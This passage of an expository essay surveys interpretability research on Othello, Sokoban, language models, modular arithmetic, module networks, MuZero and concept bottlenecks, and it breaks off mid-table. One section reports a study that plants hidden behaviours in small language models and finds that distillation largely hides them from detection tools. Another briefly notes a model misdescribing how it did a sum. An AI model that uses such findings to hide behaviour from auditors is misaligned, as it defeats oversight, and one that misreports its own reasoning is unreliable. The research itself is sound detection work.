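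The choice of fact matters so much because a linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and which player that is, even though together these determine it. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black. If some weighted sum am + bt + k always equalled m × t, adding the cases m = t = 1 and m = t = −1 would give 2k = 2, while adding the two cases where m and t have opposite signs would give 2k = −2. No value of k satisfies both equations, so no such sum exists.

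The model's representation of the board suits its task, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent, not on their colours. People think in terms of black and white because they see coloured discs, but the loss gives a model no reason to represent the discs that way.

Knowing that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the matching direction to the activations, without gradient descent, and got 0.10 errors per position. Removing a disc gave 0.02. They also found a direction for whether a disc had just changed sides. Subtracting it changed the predictions as expected, though less cleanly, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the intervention.

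The model's board representation is readable and used, but not necessarily exact. A probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent. Even when a probe is accurate, the directions it reads may carry other information. The model also doesn't always need the board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board in these late positions still changed the model's moves, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the model seems to have several ways to find legal moves.

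Later work supports the basic result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

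Much of OthelloGPT remains unexplained, even though its representation of the board has been found. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe individual neurons with short rules, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine". They fitted each neuron with a decision tree that asks at most four successive questions. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² > 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

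To test the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, then compared positions where that pattern applied with positions where the move was legal for another reason. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where the pattern applied and 8% of the others. The rules therefore correctly describe what many of the neurons do. But in most positions where the pattern applied, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so other parts of the model must support it too.

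### Plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards alone. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Unlike systems such as MuZero, the network has no module for predicting what will happen next in the game.

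They guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Their probe for each square used only the 32 activations at the corresponding position in the network, so it had just 160 weights. It did far better than the same kind of probe given the puzzle itself. Giving the probe the activations at the eight neighbouring positions too hardly helped, which means that the information about each square is stored at that square's position in the network.

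Some of this tidiness is due to human engineering. The network's designers gave its layers the same 8 × 8 grid as the puzzle and connected each position to its neighbours. This made it natural for information about a square to stay at the matching position, though the designers didn't specify that the activations there should describe future moves on that square.

The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the paths grew from both ends at once, and the network switched from a short route that turned out to be blocked to a longer one. Bush and colleagues then changed the activations that represent the plan, and could steer the agent into forming and carrying out plans the researchers chose, which shows that the agent uses the plan to act.

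*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) replaced the network's output module with much simpler probes for the plan, and got the agent to generalise beyond the kind of puzzle it was trained on. It also found that extra computation before a move helps by stopping the agent from acting before the plan has settled. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later traced how the network's filters build up the plan, which is closer to explaining how the network works than to identifying what it contains.

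### Facts inside large language models

Researchers know in advance which facts matter in a board game but not in ordinary text, so work on language models relies more on sparse dictionaries. Anthropic's circuit tracing method trains a dictionary to imitate some of a model's layers, then tracks how the dictionary's features affect each other and the output on a particular prompt.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features related to Texas before answering "Austin". Replacing these with features for California, taken from another prompt, changed the answer to "Sacramento". In another case, the model activated features for a possible rhyming word before it started writing the line. Suppressing those features made it end the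 line differently.

These results show that the model uses these features, which is quite striking because nobody trained it to have a Texas feature. But they concern selected prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues said they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The dictionary also only approximates the original layers, and people name its features. The Dallas experiment doesn't show that the Texas features carry information only about Texas.

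A language model also need not represent a fact with a single feature. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the same model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. They found that the model represents this number as a position along a curve in activation space. A sparse dictionary splits the curve into many features that each cover a range of lengths. Each feature correctly indicates its own range, but someone who looked at them one at a time could miss that they all represent the same number.

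### Right answers from unexpected parts

All of these networks contained something close to a fact that people already had in mind, but a network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, did not. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers a and b modulo 113. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, but the network turns each number into an angle.

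On a clock, 9 o'clock is at 270° and 5 o'clock at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this with sines and cosines. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it represents the inputs by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and combines them using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the corresponding formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. With k = 1 the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours about 0.998, which isn't much of a difference. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. They all agree on the right answer, but favour different wrong ones.

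The network's parts are easy to read once researchers know to look for sines and cosines, and removing the important frequencies ruins its performance. So the network is interpretable, but only to someone who has guessed the right algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that modest changes to the architecture and training settings can lead to a different algorithm for the same sums, so a guess that is right for one network can be wrong for another.

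Large language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic by combining many narrow rules rather than by the school method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that several models rely on many neurons that each implement one such rule. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when an operand leaves a certain remainder after division. No single rule is enough to determine the answer, but each raises the probability of some answers, and the correct one usually gets the most support.

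Lindsey and colleagues saw something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one. No part of these calculations represents the carried digit, so a probe or intervention designed around the textbook method would target the wrong thing.

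In a more ambitious test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict well. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a simple formula that matched its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formulas they found were nothing like this law, and varied with the solar systems they used.

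Unlike a probe, this test measures which new tasks the model learns easily, so a failure doesn't prove that no part of the original model represented the force. It does suggest that the model wasn't relying on one law that it could apply everywhere. It may not have needed one, because a planet's next position can be predicted fairly well from its recent ones.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to models of Othello and found that the models tend to treat different boards alike if the same moves are legal on both. This is consistent with the earlier results, since a model can use the board to find legal moves and still be poor at learning new tasks about it. But it is a reason not to call the representation a complete model of the game.

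*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that produce the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing among random variations. Kumar and colleagues trained the others by gradient descent to reproduce those pictures. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight mostly distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured, entangled representation and suggest that large models may have it too.

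Generalizing from these networks is a big step, since they are tiny and each draws only one picture, and a winking skull is an informal measure of readability. Picbreeder's visitors also judged only the output and didn't choose the parts, but they kept selecting for new things they found interesting instead of aiming at a fixed picture from the beginning. So parts might be readable without anyone specifying them, but networks that reach the same output by different paths can have very different parts.

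### Changing the objective or the data

If training mostly creates detectors for facts that help with the final output, training for a different output should produce different detectors. Bau and colleagues tested this by comparing networks of the same design trained on different tasks. Networks trained to classify scenes had a larger number of distinct detectors than networks trained to classify objects, perhaps because recognising several objects helps to identify a scene.

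Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as restoring the colours of a photograph or putting its pieces in order. Those examined had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The kinds of detectors often fit the task. The colouring network, which received only black-and-white input, had almost no colour detectors, and a network trained to match images with sounds had some detectors for people and cars.

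This comparison does not show that human labels are necessary for object detectors, because the self-supervised tasks of 2017 were fairly weak and the architecture it used, AlexNet, is now very old. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found that a newer self-supervised method produces attention maps that outline objects more clearly than those of supervised networks.

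The best-known proposal about how training data affect interpretability is the diversity hypothesis, from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Under this hypothesis, readable features arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. A network that sees lane markings only on one straight motorway might use many different shortcuts to find them. If it also sees them in towns, in the rain and around bends, fewer shortcuts will work, and detecting the markings themselves becomes the better solution.

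Hilton and colleagues studied an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. They found features for coins, enemies and obstacles, and could edit the network so that it failed to detect particular hazards. When they trained agents on fewer levels, the features became harder to interpret and the agents did worse on new levels. This fits the hypothesis that interpretable features tend to arise when, and only when, the training data is diverse enough, but one game doesn't establish the "only when" part. People judged which features were interpretable, and others might judge them differently.

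The Othello experiments offer an indirect test. Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 110,000 championship games, and even their best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on random games. The hypothesis predicts this gap, because random play covers a much wider variety of positions. But the championship dataset was also about 180 times smaller, and experts choose moves for reasons other than legality. In the model trained on random games, the squares that affected a prediction were nearly always those that make the move legal, while in the championship model many other squares also affected predictions.

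### One behaviour trained in seven ways

The networks in all of these comparisons also differed in what they could do. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to hold behaviour fixed and vary only how a model learned it. A model organism here is a model that researchers have deliberately given an odd behaviour so they can test whether interpretability tools will find it.

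The experiment measured how easily a tool detects the planted behaviour, not whether the model's parts match facts. A tool could detect an obsession with submarines from a crude shift in the activations, even if no part of the model stood for submarines. The experiment still shows how much the inside of a model can depend on training when the behaviour stays nearly the same.

The researchers built 61 models from two small language models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. They used three behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines whenever the military does. There were seven training techniques. Three of them continue training a finished model:

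- on example conversations that show the behaviour;
- on documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that contain it indirectly;
- on pairs of answers, one of which the model should prefer (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).

Each of these also had a version with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in, making six in total. To make the seventh, integrated DPO, more realistic, the researchers worked the behaviour into the preference data from OLMo's original training and repeated that stage.

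All the techniques use a loss on the final text, so none specifies what any part should do. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models for each behaviour showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the models showed the behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The models rarely showed the behaviour where it didn't belong (0.14% of the time on average). The researchers excluded some submarine models from the main results because their ordinary output revealed the behaviour.

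They tested four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds the average difference between the altered and original models' activations, to see whether the behaviour appears in unrelated text. The logit lens shows which words a middle layer's activations would favour if they were the model's final activations. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for how representations change between layers, so it works better than the logit lens in early layers.

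The tools' success varied widely between models with the same behaviour, but there was no simple ranking of the training techniques. A technique that made one behaviour easy to detect could make another hard to detect, and the ranking also changed between tools and sometimes between the two base models. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance doesn't seem to explain the variation, although the researchers only had the resources to check this for one behaviour. Switching from existing text to synthetic data made the submarine behaviour harder to detect.

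Integrated DPO came closest to a consistent effect. It was nearly always among the two least detectable techniques with activation oracles and steering, though the logit lens results for Italian food were an exception. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, detection became clearly harder in two, became clearly easier in two, and stayed about the same in four. This shows that more varied data doesn't always change readability in the same direction, but it doesn't directly test the diversity hypothesis, because the extra data was unrelated to the behaviour.

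Distillation had a larger effect. Here a fresh model, the student, learns from text written by a model that already has the behaviour, its teacher. The researchers made 96 students this way, always using a different base model from the teacher's. Activation oracles identified the behaviour much less often in the students:

| Models | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all techniques | 41.1% |
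| Trained directly, integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers given DPO after training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, so a weaker behaviour can't account for the drop. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the text used to plant a behaviour often has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that the tools pick up. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it would not inherit the trace. If they are right, some of the earlier success in finding planted behaviours came from detecting strange training data.

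## Modules with names, trained only on the final result

Engineers can choose a network's modules, their names and their connections before training, then train all the weights using only the loss on the final answer. The result looks like a program that someone could read line by line. But the loss doesn't measure whether a module's output matches its name, so the argument about the lane detector also applies here.

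### A network that counts black dogs

A neural module network answers a question by turning the question into a program and running it. To judge whether the sentence "there is one black dog" is true, it has to compute count(filter[black](find[dogs])). The find module should pick out all the dogs, filter should keep the black ones, and count should give the number left.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured whether the modules do these jobs. The network's task was to decide whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per photograph, and a pretrained model called LXMERT represents each box as a list of numbers. The find and filter modules then give every box a probability. For example, to count black dogs when the boxes contain a black dog, a white dog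 and a sofa, find should output (1, 1, 0) for the dogs, filter should narrow this to (1, 0, 0) for the black dog, and count should output 1.

The researchers supplied the correct program for each sentence and told each module which words to look at, so a badly chosen program could not cause errors. But the basic version of the network learned only from whether its final "true" or "false" was right.

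For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module ought to select. Precision P is the share of a module's selected boxes that match the experts' boxes, and recall R is the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Even perfect modules would average only 0.89, because the detector doesn't always propose a suitable box.

With the most flexible count module, the network judged 71.2% of sentences correctly, nearly as many as LXMERT, which has no modules (71.7%). The network's modules scored 0.11. In one example, the count module correctly answered "three" even though the find module had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

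The exact score depends on the scoring rule. Subramanian and colleagues averaged over examples, but averaging over every use of a module gives 0.39, and a rule more lenient about near misses gives 0.25. The network with the flexible count module came last under every rule they tried, so the comparison between networks is more reliable than the figure of 0.11.

### How modules take over each other's work

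The flexible `count` module receives both the probabilities and the descriptions of the boxes. It adds up the descriptions, weighted by the probabilities, and passes the sum through a small neural network. Suppose `find` gives every box the same probability. The sum is then proportional to the average of the boxes' descriptions, and a sufficiently expressive network might still estimate the number of black dogs from it. If the network succeeds, the loss is low and training does little to correct `find`.

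A simpler count module adds up the probabilities. If the total is too high, training directly corrects the modules that produced them. The count module has no weights of its own, so it can't learn to do their work. But it counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one dog. A third version, with fewer than 300 parameters, learns to ignore overlapping boxes and low probabilities, but doesn't receive the descriptions either.

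Both of these modules raised the score to 0.28. They get their information about the objects from the probabilities, much as the final prediction in a concept bottleneck depends on its named variables. So the design forces count to use the output of find and filter, but doesn't ensure that output is correct. If find outputs (1, 0, 0) and filter lets everything through, the network still counts one black dog, and the loss is the same as under the intended division of labour.

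To check "All the dogs are black", the network must compare count(find[dogs]) with count(filter[black](find[dogs])). If find returned only black dogs, the two counts would always be equal, and the network would wrongly accept the sentence whenever there was a white dog. Using the same module in many programs should therefore push it towards its intended job.

Context weakens this pressure. LXMERT's representation of "dogs" also carries information about the words around it, so the find module can select only the black dogs for one sentence and all the dogs for another. In one example, find[llamas] missed every llama in the picture, presumably because the sentence also contained the word "eating" and none of the llamas were eating. When the researchers blanked out all the words that a module wasn't supposed to use, find selected the llamas.

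Subramanian and colleagues also pretrained the *find* and *filter* modules on questions such as "Are there any red cars?", using labels that marked the correct boxes. This is local training, although they didn't use such labels for the main task.

| Network | Accuracy | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count by adding probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
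| Count that allows for overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with context and pretraining | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, without context, with pretraining | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best network was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the flexible one, which seems a modest loss for modules that match their names four times as well. But its score of 0.47 is only about half of the ceiling. Without box labels, the best score was 0.33, so changes to the design alone brought limited improvement.

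Individual scores also varied widely around the average. In the best network, find[dogs] scored 0.71 but find[safety pin] only 0.05. A module gets fewer training examples of rare objects, and small objects are harder to mark with a box.

### Missing modules and questions about text

The same paper tested a network that answers questions, many involving numbers, about passages of text. For "the longest touchdown", the program is find-max-num(find[touchdown]), where find marks every touchdown and find-max-num picks the longest. Leaving out a module changes what the remaining ones learn. Without find-max-num, the program shrinks to find[touchdown], and find has to learn to pick the longest touchdown by itself to get the right answer.

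A module called extract-answer predicts the answer directly from the passage, which helps with questions that the other modules can't express. But whenever the network uses it, the other modules get no training on that question, and the language model that encodes the passage learns to do the reasoning internally.

Each text module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. Annotators marked the correct stretches of text for 215 questions, and the researchers measured the mismatch as

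I = −Σ log(probability given to stretch i)

A lower mismatch is better, but zero isn't always possible. If a passage mentions three touchdowns, a perfect find module would give each a probability of 1/3, so the mismatch would be 3 × log 3 ≈ 3.3. A module that nearly missed one, giving probabilities of 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495, would have a mismatch of about 6.0.

| Text network | Answer score (higher is better) | Module mismatch (lower is better) |
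|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with extract-answer | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs, without extract-answer | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example programs, no module labels | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example programs and module labels | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Example programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

Removing extract-answer made the modules more faithful but the answers worse. Training with module labels improved both faithfulness and answers. The labels came from automatic rules and covered only the modules that find numbers and dates, but the mismatch of the ordinary find module also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6. Apparently, when one module performs its intended function, the other modules have less to compensate for.

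Subramanian and colleagues call the 8.4 in the last row a deterioration. That makes sense only if they are comparing it with 6.5, so the network without sorting modules presumably had module labels too.

On the photographs, more faithful modules did not cope better with new combinations, although one might expect them to. The researchers tested three networks on programs that were longer than those in training, had more filters, or combined two modules never seen together. The network with the least faithful modules tended to do best.

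On text, by contrast, module labels raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3. The network was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than" with the correct programs supplied. A likely explanation is that the new questions reuse the module that finds the numbers. If that module had learned to favour large numbers because the training questions asked for maximums, it would pass few small numbers to the module that picks the minimum. The image modules were much less reliable even at their best, which may be why combining them in new ways didn't help. With one favourable test and three unfavourable ones, the results don't establish that faithful modules generally transfer better.

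### MuZero's private rules

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has modules with more ambitious names. AlphaZero used the real rules of the game to search ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three networks:

- The representation network h turns what the agent has observed into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o).
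- The dynamics network g takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction network f estimates from a hidden state which moves are promising and how well the game will go: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

To choose a move, MuZero starts from s⁰, tries out sequences of actions by applying g repeatedly, and uses f to judge where they lead. In training, it follows the actions of a recorded game for five steps and reduces

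L = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖²

where the last term penalises large weights. The reward target is the reward the agent actually received. The value target is the result of the game or, in Atari games, the rewards of the next few steps plus an estimate of what follows. The policy target comes from the search. The position on the board after each move isn't among the targets, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say explicitly that the hidden state need not match the true state of the game.

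The dynamics network can therefore learn its own rules. It could represent two positions with the same hidden state if they call for the same moves and lead to the same results. It could also use a scrambled code, like the lane detector's 2l + r and l + r, without changing its predictions, as long as all three networks used that code.

In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a learner can recover the real state from costs alone in a simple class of problems. In these problems, the state changes linearly, with some noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the controls. The result requires that every aspect of the state eventually affects the cost, along with some other standard conditions. The recovered state is scaled by how much each direction matters to the cost, and it may be rotated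 or reflected. Costs alone don't determine the rotation or reflection because, after the scaling, the cumulative cost depends on the squared length of the state, apart from noise and a constant, and rotations and reflections don't change length.

Their analysis also exposes a problem with the interface between the networks. A model that learns only from the costs of the current and next states may represent the two in differently rotated coordinates, so Tian and colleagues fit an extra matrix to align them. They say MuZero avoids this problem because it predicts several steps ahead, so g has to take its own output as input.

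That doesn't force g to produce the same hidden state that h would give for the same position. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The true state is just the car's position and velocity. They found that h had learned, from rewards alone, to preserve most of this two-dimensional space. But h curved and stretched the space, placing states close together if the car could get quickly from one to the other.

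They then computed the states for the same successful run in two ways, either applying h to each real observation or applying h only to the first observation and g from then on. The two sets of states should have matched, but g's lay in a completely different region from h's. Someone who learned to read positions from h's output could misread the same positions in g's.

The agents could still act on g's predictions, and they kept solving the task when de Vries and colleagues let them see the real state only once every ten steps. Adding a loss on the difference between the two routes, or on reconstructing the observations, brought the routes closer together. Both losses also sped up learning on MountainCar, but neither helped on CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

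### Where the learned model matches the game

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions actually earned in CartPole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The predictions were very accurate for short sequences but got worse for longer ones, even within the number of steps used in training. They were also less accurate for actions that the agent was unlikely to choose, whereas a network that had learned the rules of a game could predict the consequences of bad moves as well as good ones.

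They then had the agent plan from scratch, without its learned preferences among moves or its value estimates. In CartPole, this worked much worse than the same search using the real game. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. He and colleagues conclude that the learned preferences save time and also keep the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. The dynamics network seems to describe only what happens when this particular agent plays, although its name suggests that it describes the game in general.

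The evidence from board games is more favourable. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's search with its learned model performed as well as a search with the real rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. The search also used the learned preferences, which made the test easier than planning from scratch, but a model with badly wrong dynamics would probably have failed it.

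Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures of the game. For 9×9 Go and the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed mostly accurate for a few predicted moves but became blurry by the twentieth. In three Atari games, the pictures deteriorated faster, especially for small moving objects. The search also tried illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded boards for these were blurry too.

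The decoder's loss was part of the training and encouraged the hidden states to encode the board, so these results don't show that ordinary MuZero represents the game this clearly. But adding the decoder had little consistent effect on performance, which shows that MuZero's networks can represent the board without playing noticeably worse.

Information missing from the decoded picture may still be present in the model. The decoder couldn't reproduce the ball in Breakout, yet the agent played well, which would be difficult without some information about where the ball was. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

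An inaccurate model can also support good play if its errors cancel, so good play isn't enough to show that the dynamics network describes the game. Guei and colleagues found that the predicted values in Go were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the search reduced the error by averaging over many states. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, very large searches made the agents play worse.

### Modules without assigned jobs

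Engineers can also divide a network into modules without deciding what each one is for. In a mixture-of-experts language model, a layer contains several alternative blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Swapping two experts and updating the router to match leaves the model's output unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which expert does which job, though some division of labour might still lower it.

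*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) studied this with artificial data generated by known rules, where the ideal division would be one module per rule. Modular networks trained end to end fell short of that ideal and did worse than networks for which the researchers specified the module to use for each example.

Early results from language models were mixed. "Mixtral of Experts" (2024), which describes a model with eight experts per layer, reported no obvious pattern in which topics went to which expert, although some experts seemed to specialise in features of syntax, such as the indentation of computer code. Later that year, "OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models", which describes a model with 64 smaller experts per layer, reported much stronger specialisation, including by type of text.

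Even when an expert specialises strongly in this way, the router's choices show only which tokens it receives, not what it does with them. An expert that handles most of the computer code in a model's input might be checking brackets, keeping track of variable names or doing many unrelated things.

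## Parts trained on facts that people have labelled

The module networks became more faithful when researchers also trained some modules on labels for those modules' outputs. A concept bottleneck extends this to every variable in a layer. Each variable is named after a fact, called a concept, and has its own labels. All information from the input to the final prediction must pass through this layer. The driving system would have a concept bottleneck if people had measured both lane distances for every training image and the steering module received only the two estimates.

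*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to train such a model. An encoder g turns the input x into estimated concepts ĉ = g(x), and a final part f turns these into a prediction f(ĉ). People label each training example with its true concepts c and the right answer y. The concept loss L_c measures the error in ĉ, and the task loss L_y measures the error in the prediction.

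- Independent training reduces L_c(g(x), c) for the encoder and, separately, L_y(f(c), y) for the final part, which learns from the true concepts.
- Sequential training produces the same encoder, then reduces L_y(f(g(x)), y) for the final part alone, so that it learns from the estimates it will actually receive.
- Joint training adjusts both together to reduce L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_c(g(x), c).

The weight λ spans the range between end-to-end and local training. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect, and as λ grows, joint training approaches the sequential kind. If φ stands for the encoder's parameters, the slopes that change them are

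∂L/∂φ = (∂L_y/∂ĉ + λ ∂L_c/∂ĉ) · ∂ĉ/∂φ

The first term in the brackets pushes each concept towards whatever value would improve the final prediction. The second pushes it towards the labelled value, and λ determines which has more influence when they conflict.

### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tried all three methods on two tasks. The first was grading knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 x-rays and ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second was telling apart 200 bird species, using 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as black wings. For comparison, they trained a standard model end to end without concept labels, then trained linear probes to predict the concepts from its layers.

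| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard, with probes | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |

(The errors for knees are root mean square errors, and those for birds are the share of wrong answers.)

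On the x-rays, the bottleneck cost no accuracy. With about a quarter of the training data, the sequential model even did as well as the standard model did with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which everything is linear. With plenty of data, the independent model's avoidable error is at most

(kσ_Y²/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

times the standard model's, where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input dimensions, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the answers and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answers, the bound is 0.1. Labels are therefore most useful when a few clean concepts stand between a large input and a noisy answer.

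On the birds, local training raised the species error from 0.175 to about 0.24, and joint training removed most of that increase. Joint training used λ = 0.01 for each concept, compared with 1 for the x-rays, which let the encoder adjust the attributes more to improve species prediction.

Training on the labels also made the concepts easier to read from the model. Probes on the standard bird model got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for the locally trained encoders. The probes also had a lower F1 score, a measure that gives no credit for correctly predicting that an attribute is absent (0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottleneck models). The standard model had learned something about many of the attributes, but people who knew which ones they wanted got much better results by training for them.

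A bottleneck also makes interventions simple, because one can replace an estimated concept with its true value and rerun the final part. On the x-rays, replacing two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten were replaced, as one would expect, since its final part had learned from true concepts. Without any replacements, it did slightly worse than the others. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts, which suggests that its final part had learned to rely on values that differed from the true ones.

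On the birds, interventions helped the independent model most. They did not help the joint model, partly because its final part took raw scores as input. These scores can be any number, so there was no obvious one to enter for "this bird has black wings". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they trained the final part on probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, interventions worked better, but the species error rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

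On the x-rays, interventions helped less when the final part of the model was linear, although such models were about as accurate as the others before any intervention. This difference remains unexplained. A model's accuracy on the concepts and the task is evidently not enough to predict what will happen when someone changes a concept.

### How a correct concept can give away the answer

Leakage is one reason. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms. In concepts-task leakage, a learned concept says more about the answer than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, it says more about the other concepts. They measure the first with

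CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and I(ĉ, y) is how much knowing ĉ reduces it. The interconcept leakage (ICL) score compares two learned concepts with the two true ones in the same way, but divides by √(H(ĉ₁)H(ĉ₂)) for the learned pair and √(H(c₁)H(c₂)) for the true pair.

Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent coin tosses and the answer y is 1 if either of them is 1. The encoder has learned the following values for c₁:

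| c₁ | c₂ | y | Learned value of c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
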